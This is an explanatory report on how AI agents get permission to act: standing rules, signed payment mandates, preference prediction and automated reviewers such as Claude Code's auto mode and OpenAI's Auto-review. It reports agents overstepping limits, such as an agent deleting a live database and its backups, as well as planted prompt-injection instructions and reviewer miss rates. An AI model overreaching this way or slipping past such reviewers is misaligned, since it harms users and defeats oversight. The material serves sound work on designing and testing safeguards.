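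To distinguish the ride from the lounge pass, a rule needs more of the six parts, as in "up to $50, for transport I have asked for". Yan suggests that the software could show the user examples of the requests an "ask" rule will send her, or propose a narrower rule after she has approved several similar requests. The narrower rule could allow messages to one person but still ask about new recipients.

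The participants did not notice the weaker protection, and the three groups felt about equally in control. A company that judged its permission system by asking users how they felt would therefore miss the difference.

Yan's preprint covers a single scripted day on which no one's money or messages were at stake, and people might guard their own bank records more closely. More than half of the rules group also joined after random assignment had ended, although the gap was similar, at 25.0 points, among the people assigned at random. The experiment shows that a screen with "allow", "ask" and "never" can leave most decisions unmade, but it doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless, because the three systems differed in several ways at once.

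### Rules that allow almost anything

Programmers often have the opposite problem. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule letting it run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, a program that runs other programs.

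A rule that allows only Python still permits nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data to another computer. Anthropic regards such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing every command. It isn't entirely clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly everyone with a rule had one this broad if the figures cover all users, but about half did if they cover only users with a rule.

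The share was growing by about one percentage point a week, and 62% of users had either switched off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic published these figures to support its move to automated review, but they come from users' settings and actions, so they don't depend on users' memory or candor.

These rules are probably broad partly because people write them while the prompts are annoying them. A rule for Python stops hundreds of prompts, while a narrower rule stops only one kind. The user benefits immediately and may never see the downside. Yan's participants, by contrast, set their rules before seeing any prompts and had little reason to grant extra permissions.

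Software can disregard consent that is too broad. Claude Code's auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run any code, but still applies narrower ones before the automated reviewer checks an action. The broad rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. A company can also add prohibitions that hold even if an employee asks the agent to break them.

A better remedy would be to make narrow rules as easy to create as broad ones. After the agent has run the same test program three times, the software could offer to allow that program in that folder. This would remove most of the repetitive prompts without allowing everything else that Python can do.

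### A signed limit on spending

Payments suit standing permissions because amounts and recipients are easy to state and check. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns a spending permission into a signed document, called a mandate, that other companies can verify. Google released version 0.2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would use AP2 as a starting point for its own specifications for agent purchases.

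AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* distinguishes two situations. If the user is present, she approves the finished order. If she is away, she signs the conditions beforehand and the agent completes the order within them. Suppose that a travel company sells flights and hotels together, and the user wants the agent to buy a package to Lisbon for under €900 while she is in meetings. The purchase would go roughly like this:

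1. **The agent repeats the request.** It tells her what it thinks she wants: a flight out on Wednesday evening and back on Friday night, with a hotel near the venue, for at most €900.
2. **It drafts two open mandates.** The checkout mandate states what it may buy, and the payment mandate states how much it may spend and by what means. Both name a cryptographic key that belongs to this agent, so that another program can't use them. They should also expire as soon as the task allows.
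3. **The user signs.** She sees the conditions on a "trusted surface", an approval screen that must run without a language model, and confirms them with a fingerprint, for example.
4. **The agent finds a package for €880.** The travel company signs its offer. The agent then closes the mandates by signing versions that refer to this exact offer.
5. **Others check the conditions.** The travel company compares the offer with the checkout mandate. The provider of the user's payment details, and the card network where there is one, compare the payment with the payment mandate. Ordinary program code has to do this checking.
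6. **Everyone keeps a receipt.** In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user authorised and what the agent bought.

If the best package costs €940, the check fails and the agent can't pay. Unlike Yue's instruction to wait, the limit doesn't depend on the agent's memory, because the companies that handle the payment have their own copy of it. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant such as the travel company can also make the user come back to confirm the purchase or give more details if it isn't sure it can meet the request.

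The mandate contains most of the six parts of a standing permission: the kind of action, the object, the limit, the recipient if the user names one, and the expiry date. A short expiry reduces the need to revoke the mandate, since an unused one soon becomes invalid. The travel company and the payment provider see only the conditions they need for their own checks, so the user doesn't have to show them her whole plan.

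The scheme is less convenient if she books the flight and the hotel from different companies. AP2 forbids an agent to use one open mandate for several purchases, so she would need a separate mandate for each. If she allowed €400 for the flight and €500 for the hotel, the agent couldn't book a €412 flight, even if the hotel cost only €470 and the total was under €900. The protocol lets developers define new kinds of conditions, but for a shared budget somebody would have to keep a running total across both sellers.

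Mandates also cover only payments. They don't stop the agent from moving the wrong meeting or emptying the inbox, and with most mail and calendar services, no independent company checks what the user allowed.

The signature proves that she approved the conditions, but she may have approved them as quickly as Android users accepted a list of permissions. The agent drafts the mandate, so if it misunderstood her request, the mistake goes into the document, and the repeated request and the approval screen are her chances to spot it. If she wanted free cancellation and the draft doesn't mention it, the agent can book a non-refundable hotel and every later check will pass.

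## Learning preferences from earlier decisions

Preference learning uses a user's earlier decisions, corrections and edits, or those of similar users, to predict what she would decide. For example, the user who forgot to ask for free cancellation may have chosen it for each of her last ten hotels. An agent with a record of those bookings could add the condition to the draft mandate, and she would only have to confirm it. If preference learning works, users get many of the benefits of standing rules without having to write them.

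### From a record to a prediction

The system first needs a record. For each request, it stores what the agent wanted to do, the circumstances and the user's response. Some responses reveal more than others:

| Response | Example | What it reveals | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | She lets the agent move a team meeting | She didn't object this time | Whether she read the request, or would agree again |
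| Denial | She refuses a hotel | Something was wrong | Whether it was the price, the location or the dates |
| Edit | She cuts an apology from a message to a client | What she wanted instead | Whether she wants the same for other recipients |
| Correction | She writes, "No flights before 8 a.m." | A preference in her own words | Which exceptions she would accept |

To predict her answer to a new request, the system can look for similar requests in her record, check what people with similar records decided, or calculate a score from features of the request. If she seems very likely to approve, the system lets the action go ahead. If she seems very likely to refuse, it can block the action. Otherwise it asks her. As with Horvitz's thresholds, the system should require a higher probability of approval when an unwanted action would do more harm.

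Since a prediction isn't consent, the system can use it to choose between two flights within her budget, but not to approve the €940 trip.

Researchers tried similar predictions on phones. Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Follow My Recommendations*, built an assistant that recommended settings for app permissions. Wijesekera and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, trained a model on people's past decisions and the circumstances of each request, so that the phone would ask only when the model was unsure. A phone has a short list of resources to protect, such as the camera and the location, while an agent keeps encountering new types of data. Even notable studies of older voice assistants covered only 15 types, according to Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*.

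### What people would let an agent share

Wu and colleagues studied one kind of permission, whether an agent may pass a piece of the user's data to a tool. They recruited 205 people in the United States and removed two for invalid responses. The participants imagined training a personal assistant. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a later paper that reuses the data, says they were asked to picture this in the year 2049. The scenarios covered eight areas of life, including travel, health and finance. In each of 20 permission questions, the participants allowed or refused to share particular data. They could make either answer permanent ("always" or "never") or have the assistant ask again next time.

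When the task needed the data, people chose "always" for 34% of requests on average and "never" for 11%, and wanted the assistant to ask again about the other 55%. The share of "always" answers ranged from 22% for finance to 56% for entertainment. It also varied within the travel scenarios, where participants chose "always" for 44% of requests involving the calendar but only 18% of those involving cloud storage, from which the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans. A single prediction for all travel requests would therefore be too crude.

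Individual people were fairly consistent, and many gave similar answers. Among pairs of participants who answered the same requests, about 70% agreed on at least 60% of the data types. A predictor can use this regularity, though *PrivacySIM* reports that few requests got the same answer from everyone.

### Combining one person's history with other people's

Wu and colleagues built their predictor from two parts. The first was a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which received the user's earlier decisions as examples in its prompt. Each example listed the user's request, the tool, the type of data and the decision. The prompt also included the user's age range, education and gender, and their answers about their AI use and attitude to privacy. Because the examples are ordinary text, the model can judge a new type of data without further training.

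The second part used collaborative filtering, the method film services use to recommend what similar viewers liked. It learned from "always" and "never" answers which people tended to agree, and predicted a person's missing answers from those of people who usually agreed with them. The system added this part's high-confidence predictions to the language model's prompt. For example, a prompt might include a note that the likely answer to a tax program's request for the user's social security number was "deny".

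The researchers tested the system on 7,563 decisions by 181 people, always on questions they had held back from that person's history:

| Method | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy at high confidence | Share of requests covered at high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own history | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Similar users | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Both combined | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

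The system reached the 94.4% reported in the paper's abstract by leaving about three quarters of the requests to the user. At high confidence, the combination did slightly worse than collaborative filtering alone. Its advantage is that it can handle new types of data, for which other people have not yet given any answers.

Participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a program that always answered "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time. The system was right on 85.1% of all requests. It made about half as many errors as that program would have, but its accuracy would be more impressive if participants had allowed and denied requests equally often.

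### What the error rate means over 100 requests

The system wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people would refuse and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they would allow. If an agent made 100 requests like those in the test, the user would allow about 69 and refuse about 31. If the system decided all 100, it would share data against the user's wishes about 5 times and withhold data the user was happy to share about 10 times.

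A designer could treat these errors differently, because a wrong refusal does little harm if the software asks the user instead of blocking the request. The table compares the options, using the published rates:

| | Decide everything | Grant automatically, ask instead of refusing | Decide only at high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided without the user | 100 | 64 | 26 |
| Wrong automatic decisions | 15 | 5 | 1 or 2 |
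| Questions to the user | 0 | 36 | 74 |

The middle option removes nearly two thirds of the questions, but about one automatic grant in 14 is wrong. That could be acceptable for a hotel preference but not for a passport number. Even the most cautious option would make around 50 wrong decisions a year at ten requests a day.

All of these figures make the system look better than it is, because Wu and colleagues scored only the "always" and "never" answers. They left out the requests where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which were more than half of the total. Nobody knows how often the system would have been confident about those. Whenever it was, it would have made a decision the user wanted to make herself, even if it guessed her answer correctly.

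The averages also hide large differences between people. The system was right more than 90% of the time for 35% of users, but its accuracy averaged about 70% for the least predictable fifth. It was right only 49% of the time for one person, who shared freely in areas such as travel and health but refused in finance, shopping and social life. The system applied this person's habits in one group of areas to the other. Such a user needs a separate history for each area, or a system that detects its low accuracy and asks.

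Accuracy was lowest for some of the data that a travel-booking agent needs most. It was 59% for payment details and 76% for travel itineraries, compared with 100% for fitness goals and hobbies. People disagreed strongly about the first two and hardly at all about the others, so the high scores were for answers that were easy to predict.

### Starting without a history

A new user has no earlier decisions to learn from. Wu and colleagues' system was 66.9% accurate when it used only background information, such as age and attitude to privacy, slightly below the 69.3% for allowing everything. It was still safer than allowing everything, because it withheld about 69% of the data that people would refuse to share.

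Using the user's decisions from just one to four earlier queries raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, to 77.7%. Those queries may have involved more than four decisions, because a single query such as "book a flight" can involve several types of data. Using the full history of 4 to 16 queries raised accuracy to 85.1%.

Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, reanalysed the same data to ask whether a new user would want the agent to share something automatically, which is a harder and more useful question. They counted the three other answers as no. Their method, PATH, also accounts for the fact that some permissions depend on others. For example, an agent can't place an order unless it may use the card. If there is an 80% chance that the user allows use of the card, and a 50% chance that she then allows orders,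 PATH gives the order a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. PATH therefore never rates the order as more likely than the card access it requires, which can happen when each permission is predicted separately.

PATH had an AUC of 0.677 on 51 people whose answers it hadn't seen. This means that if we pick one permission that people granted and one that they didn't, PATH ranks the granted one higher about 68% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and two of the older methods did as well as PATH. On users that ChatGPT had invented, PATH scored 0.77, and on data from a mathematical simulation it scored 0.90. The tasks differed, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but they are a reason to be cautious about any predictor tested only on artificial users.

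Cui and colleagues suggest showing each user a batch of permissions that she will probably want to grant, so that she can approve them together. She still makes the decision, and a bad prediction does no harm if she spots it. But she may be tempted to accept the whole list without checking it, and any errors would then take effect with her approval.

### A score that changes with every decision

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent of that name that adjusts how often it checks in with each developer. The researchers had surveyed 21 experienced users of such agents, and 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones.

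Hedwig describes each proposed action by 13 features, such as the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. It combines them by logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

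The weights start from the designers' assumptions and change after each decision. The standard way to make this change is

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (decision − score) × feature

where the decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. The bracket is the error in the prediction, so an unexpected decision changes the weights more than an expected one.

In an invented example, an assistant scores requests to move a meeting using a constant and two features, whether the meeting is internal and whether there is less than a day's notice. Each feature is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, and the learning rate is 0.5. The user approves moving an internal meeting scheduled for next week, then refuses to move one scheduled for tomorrow.

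| | At the start | After the approval | After the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Weight for "internal" | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.76 |
| Weight for "short notice" | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.33 |
| Score for an internal meeting next week | 82% | 84% | 73% |
| Score for an internal meeting tomorrow | 62% | 66% | 42% |

The approval changes little because the score was already 82%. The constant and the weight for "internal" each rise by 0.5 × (1 − 0.82), or 0.09. The denial has a larger effect because the score was 66%, so all three values fall by 0.33. This also lowers the score for meetings next week, which the user has never complained about. With more decisions, more of the reduction would shift to the weight for short notice, but early on the system doesn't have enough data to identify which feature she objected to.

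### Three outcomes and a separate set of limits

Before Hedwig uses the score, it checks the action against hard constraints, which are limits that the software enforces. In the paper's demonstration, the developer tells Hedwig never to write to files in the folder for the live system, and it turns this into a hard constraint. It treats her wish to reuse existing code where possible as softer guidance, which the language model reads when relevant. Before saving each instruction, Hedwig shows her how it has classified it. Her approvals can change the score, but no number of them can weaken a hard constraint. A travel agent could work the same way, with the €900 limit as a hard constraint and the preference for aisle seats as guidance.

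For actions that pass this check, the score leads to one of three outcomes:

- **Above 0.90**, Hedwig lets the action proceed and mentions it only in the summary at the end of the session.
- **From 0.20 to 0.90**, it also lets the action proceed, but adds a line that marks it for inspection afterwards.
- **Below 0.20**, it stops and asks.

The middle band is surprisingly permissive. In the example above, moving tomorrow's meeting scored 66% before the user refused it. With Hedwig's limits, the assistant would have moved the meeting and told her later. Later inspection may be enough for code, because a developer can undo a bad edit. But for payments or messages to clients, the assistant should ask before taking any action that scores below the top band. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig doesn't yet account for how easily a change can be reversed.

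In a very small test, they invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, wrote 20 decisions for each and trained Hedwig on them three times. Hedwig then completed two programming tasks with 11 write operations in total, once for each developer. It checked in six times for the cautious developer and four times for the permissive one. Part of this gap may not come from the score, because Hedwig also skips some of its questions about plans when the approval rate is 90% or more.

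A language model judged that the cautious developer would want four check-ins and the permissive developer none. For the cautious developer, Hedwig made all four and two unnecessary ones, while Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in written instructions, made two. For the permissive developer, Hedwig made four and Claude Code made none. The test had one run per condition and no human users, so it shows that the mechanism works, but not that it would make developers safer or less annoyed.

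### Learning from what the user changes

A user who corrects a draft tells the agent more than one who approves or rejects it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, propose a framework called PRELUDE for using this information, and an algorithm for it called CIPHER. For a message to a client about Thursday's meeting, it would work like this:

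1. The agent looks up the most similar earlier messages and the preference it noted for each.
2. A language model combines these notes into one description, such as "formal, brief, no apologies", and the agent writes its draft accordingly.
3. The user edits the draft before she sends it.
4. If she changed more than a set amount, the model writes a new description that explains her edits. If she changed little or nothing, the system records that the old description was right.

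The underlying model stays the same, so a company doesn't have to train a separate one for each user. The user can also read the descriptions and correct them.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of text. Over 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that didn't learn. Methods that inferred a single preference for all texts increased editing of summaries by 20% to 35% over the same baseline. Playful language that suits a children's story is unwelcome in notes on an encyclopedia article, and an agent would make the same mistake if it wrote to a user's clients in the tone she uses with friends.

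Three people also tested CIPHER by editing summaries to match an assigned preference. They left 60% of its summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from an agent that was given the preference. Because the preferences were assigned, the test doesn't show how well the method works with a person's own, less consistent taste.

Hedwig applies a similar idea to code by storing a developer's corrections as short notes and giving the model the relevant ones at the start of each task. In the demonstration, the developer settled a question about the program's structure in the first session, and Hedwig did not ask it again in the second.

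A user's edits are good evidence of her preferences about wording, format and choices between acceptable options, but they reveal little about what the agent may do without asking. If she polishes a message to her client, she has shown how it should read, though the agent may still need her permission to send it.

### When an approval is a bad label

Predicting preferences from recorded decisions relies on those decisions expressing what people want, which an approval given out of fatigue doesn't do. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a system that learned from those sessions would have recorded the other 86% as approved.

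In the worked example, such labels could take effect quickly. Five approvals in a row would raise the score for next week's internal meetings from 82% to above 90%, whether or not the user had read the requests, and the system would then stop asking. If she was approving everything to get rid of the prompts, this would reward the habit without teaching the system anything about her meeting preferences.

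Even people who pay attention can mislabel a request. Wu and colleagues deliberately included some data that the task didn't need. When participants believed the data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A predictor trained on these answers would repeat the misunderstanding with confidence. It could still score well in a test, because the test would use the same mistaken answers as correct.

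A system can reduce the problem by giving approvals less weight than denials, edits and explicit corrections, since these take some effort. It could also ignore an approval that came too fast for anyone to have read the request. Hedwig's record of how carefully a developer reviews changes could be used for this. Time on screen is only a rough guide, though, since a user may leave a prompt open while doing something else.

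### One approval is not a policy

Even a careful approval may apply only once. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants said yes to 78% of the travel-booking tool's requests for data, but in well over half of these cases they added that the assistant should ask next time. A system with only an "approve" button could not distinguish these one-time approvals from lasting ones, and might treat every yes as permanent.

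A system that generalises from one decision has to guess how widely that decision applies. A user who approves a dinner reservation in Lisbon might be allowing the agent to book any restaurant, only restaurants on work trips, or only that restaurant. Yan describes Janus, a permission system whose assistant turns one decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one.

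As with standing rules, the system can propose a wider permission after the user approves several similar requests, such as dinners under €40 on work trips. If she confirms it, the system has her actual permission rather than a guess about what she wants.

### No feedback from automated actions

When a system stops asking about an action, it also stops learning whether the user still approves of it. If the user begins to mind when the agent moves her team meetings, she may never get a prompt where she can say so, and the record will still show that she approved every time she was asked. Meanwhile, the system collects many answers about the actions it is unsure of, which are a biased sample of what the agent does.

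To guarantee that PATH predicts well, Cui and colleagues assume that every permission keeps some chance of producing an observed decision, and that the observed decisions are typical of people with the same features. A system that fully automates a case breaks the first assumption.

The system can restore some of the missing feedback by asking the user about a few automated actions chosen at random. Suppose it takes 200 actions at the 94.4% accuracy of Wu and colleagues' confident cases and asks about one in 20, or ten in total. If she answers carefully, there is a 44% chance that her answers reveal at least one error, or a 97% chance if the true error rate has risen to 30%. Occasional checks will usually catch a large change in her preferences but may miss a small one. If an action is easy to undo, the system can ask afterwards, for example, "Was it right to move this meeting?"

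### Rare and costly actions

Users make the most important decisions least often, so an agent has few examples of them to learn from. A user may archive 200 messages a week but pay for a conference trip only twice a year. If she has approved all five payments the agent has proposed, her true refusal rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that she would refuse fewer than one in a hundred, the system would need about 300 consecutive approvals of similar payments.

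Other people's decisions can't fill this gap very well either, because people disagreed most about sensitive data such as account passwords and passports. Similar users may also have different budgets, employers and clients.

Here the system should abstain, asking the user instead of making a prediction. Wu and colleagues suggest stricter confidence thresholds for particular users or areas of life, and leaving out types of data on which people disagree. A designer can also set the threshold by weighing the harm of a mistake against the effort saved. If the harm of an unwanted payment is 99 times the benefit of automating a wanted one, Horvitz's formula requires 99% certainty, which five past approvals can't provide. A fixed limit enforced by the software is more reliable still, since it doesn't depend on an estimate of confidence.

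### When preferences change

A long record can also make a system slow to adapt when a user's preferences change. Suppose it checks in less often whenever the approval rate is at least 90%, as Hedwig does, and a user has approved 95 requests in a row. She then changes jobs and refuses the next ten. Her approval rate is still 90.5%, so the system continues to check in less often. If it counted only the last 20 decisions, the rate would be 50%.

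Shukla and colleagues suggest that future versions give more weight to recent decisions. Rare refusals would then count for less as they age, but a user who turned down a risky payment eight months ago presumably still wants the agent to take that into account. The system could let ordinary choices gradually count for less while keeping refusals of serious actions until the user removes them.

The agent's conduct can also change users' preferences. In Wu and colleagues' study, 17% of people never chose "always share" when the assistant requested only necessary data, compared with 26% when it also requested unnecessary data. A system could likewise ask more often after a mistake, without waiting for the user to refuse several times.

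### Letting the user see and withdraw what the system has learned

A user can't correct a preference that she doesn't know the system has inferred. The descriptions in CIPHER are short texts, so they are easy to check. One Hedwig command lists a developer's stored preferences and the limits of the three bands. Another withdraws trust from one topic without deleting the rest. Hedwig then checks in about every change to that topic, whatever the developer approved before.

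Hedwig can also display its weights, but these alone don't help much because they can be confusing. In the paper's results, the invented cautious developer refused every change to the program's public interface, which counts as a risky change. Training nevertheless moved the weight for risky changes by +0.24, which by the paper's definition favours automatic approval. Other features may have outweighed this, but a developer who looked up that weight would conclude that Hedwig had learned the opposite of what she wanted. A plain sentence with two or three examples of what will now happen without her approval would be more useful.

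The record of a user's decisions needs protection. To predict whether she will share her tax number or pregnancy data, the system records when those questions came up and what she answered. A refusal can reveal as much as an approval, because it shows what she would rather hide. Collaborative filtering requires many people's records in one place, and the prototype by Wu and colleagues puts the user's history and personal details into the prompt of a commercial language model.

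A system can limit what it stores. CIPHER stores each inferred preference with a numerical representation of the earlier text instead of the text itself. This exposes less private information, although a preference such as "prefers not to share medical appointments with her employer" is sensitive on its own. The software could keep these preferences on the user's device, delete old ones and let her exclude whole subjects from learning. It would then have to ask her about those subjects each time or apply a rule she has written.

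## Letting a second model review routine actions

An automated reviewer is a second model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. It compares each action with what she has asked for in the current conversation and with a list of things agents shouldn't do. Unlike a predictor that learns from her past decisions, it doesn't need a record of them. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced in March as a safer alternative to switching off permission checks.

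### From a proposed action to a decision

Claude Code checks an action in up to three steps:

1. **Rules.** Actions that only read files go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project. The user's own "deny" and "ask" rules also take effect before any model is involved, according to Anthropic.
2. **Fast filter.** Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, goes to a model that answers only whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
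3. **Slower check.** If the filter flags the action, the same model looks at it again and reasons step by step before it decides.

Most actions clear the filter, so only a few have to wait for the slower check.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent can keep working. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. On the Lisbon trip, a similar reviewer might block an email cancelling Thursday's meeting if the user had never mentioned cancelling it. The agent could save the email as a draft and carry on with the hotels. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the March version, it ended the run if it had no screen on which to ask.

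### Danger and authorisation

A reviewer that looked only for dangerous actions would often be wrong. It might block the agent from deleting 200 emails even though the user had asked for that, or let the agent overreach by sending her itinerary to a colleague without her asking.

The same command can also be routine in one place and disastrous in another. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly working on a task in a test environment deleted the company's live database and the backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. To judge such a deletion, a reviewer has to know which database the user meant.

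Anthropic therefore shows its reviewer the user's messages alongside the agent's tool calls. Another version it tried, which saw only the tool calls, missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

The reviewer does not receive the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one ("the user implicitly approved this earlier") could lead to a bad decision. It also does not receive the results of tool calls, which could contain planted instructions. As a result, it sometimes lacks context. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

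For a few actions, the user's permission isn't enough. Anthropic wants the reviewer to never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions: ordinary actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real cases of overreach that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, and invented attempts to leak data.

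| | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed (1,000 actions) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removed most of the false alarms, but it also let through some of the overreach that the filter had caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

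In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), which the reviewer took as permission to overwrite the code's history. It also treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions, a mistake preference predictors can also make. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

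Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be false alarms. If 10 actions in 10,000 are overreach, the reviewer would block about 8 of them and about 40 ordinary actions, so only one block in six would be justified. A user who received all these blocks would soon learn to approve the blocked actions without checking them, which is a good reason to send blocks to the agent first.

The false-alarm rate also affects how to read reports from customers. At a rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 ordinary actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes for Anthropic that the software company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure if Gusto's sessions were typically about that long.

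The 17% is a rate per action, so the risk over a whole task can be higher, because an agent may try more than once. If the reviewer's errors were independent, an agent that attempted three versions of the same overreach would get at least one past the reviewer 43% of the time, before three blocks in a row could bring the user back. The errors are probably not independent, though, and the instruction to find a safer route should make repeated attempts less common.

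### The comparison with people in August 2026

In Anthropic's tester experiment, auto mode's block rate of 89% (937 of 1,053 commands) stayed the same however long the session lasted.

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the reviewer allowed. Both stopped another 137, and neither caught the remaining 110. Requiring approval from both would have let 110 commands through, compared with 116 for the reviewer alone, so adding these testers would have made almost no difference. People who see fewer prompts might do better, though Yan's participants did not.

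The reviewer caught 83% in March and 89% in August, but this doesn't show that it improved, because the August commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 earlier cases often depended on what a user had meant. The testers' 13.6% also can't be used to estimate how people would do on those 52 cases, since employees had stopped some of them. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step back for somebody who checks every action carefully.

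Anthropic also examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent caused serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

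These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10 of every 10,000 sessions in both modes, and the safety system flags 159 of the manual sessions but 417 of those in auto mode. The shares would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

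On the other hand, if auto mode sessions contain more actions, they have more chances to go wrong, so a comparison per action might favour auto mode more strongly. Like the tester experiment, the result shows no sign that auto mode is worse than ordinary manual approval, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team subscriptions on 14 August 2026, unless the user had already chosen another mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three subscriptions.

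Anthropic notes that its published data apply only to Claude Code. Programmers can undo many of an agent's mistakes, and the reviewer's errors on coding tasks may be a poor guide to its errors with email, calendars and shopping.

Some of the customers Anthropic chose to present already treat such actions differently. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his own programming but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code. A cloud engineer at Gusto checks each call by hand when he works on live systems. On the Lisbon trip, the reviewer would similarly check the agent's actions in the inbox, and the user would check the message to the client.

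### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its programming agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and websites it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer examines only requests to go beyond those limits, so everything the sandbox allows runs without review.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of the refused actions and asked the user about the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720.

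The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests from OpenAI's own staff. Trębacz and colleagues offer this as a measure of usability. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The OpenAI reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach, but that figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 83%, which came from real cases.

The two companies also show their reviewers different information. OpenAI's reviewer can read the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls, and can look up missing facts. This lets it check where the name of a job came from, but also exposes it to planted instructions and the agent's own justifications. A user who disagrees with a block can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then takes the approval into account but can still refuse.

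Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test both products in 72 scenarios with planted instructions, running each scenario ten times. Anthropic reports that none of the planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with the permission checks switched off, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of what a reviewer can add, because the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI had already released a newer version of Auto-review when Anthropic published these figures.

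### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found much higher error rates when requests are ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch, using AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for maintenance work on software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open exactly what to change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was.

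Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because its rules allow edits inside the project without review. Those edits made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Of the 160 actions that reached the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

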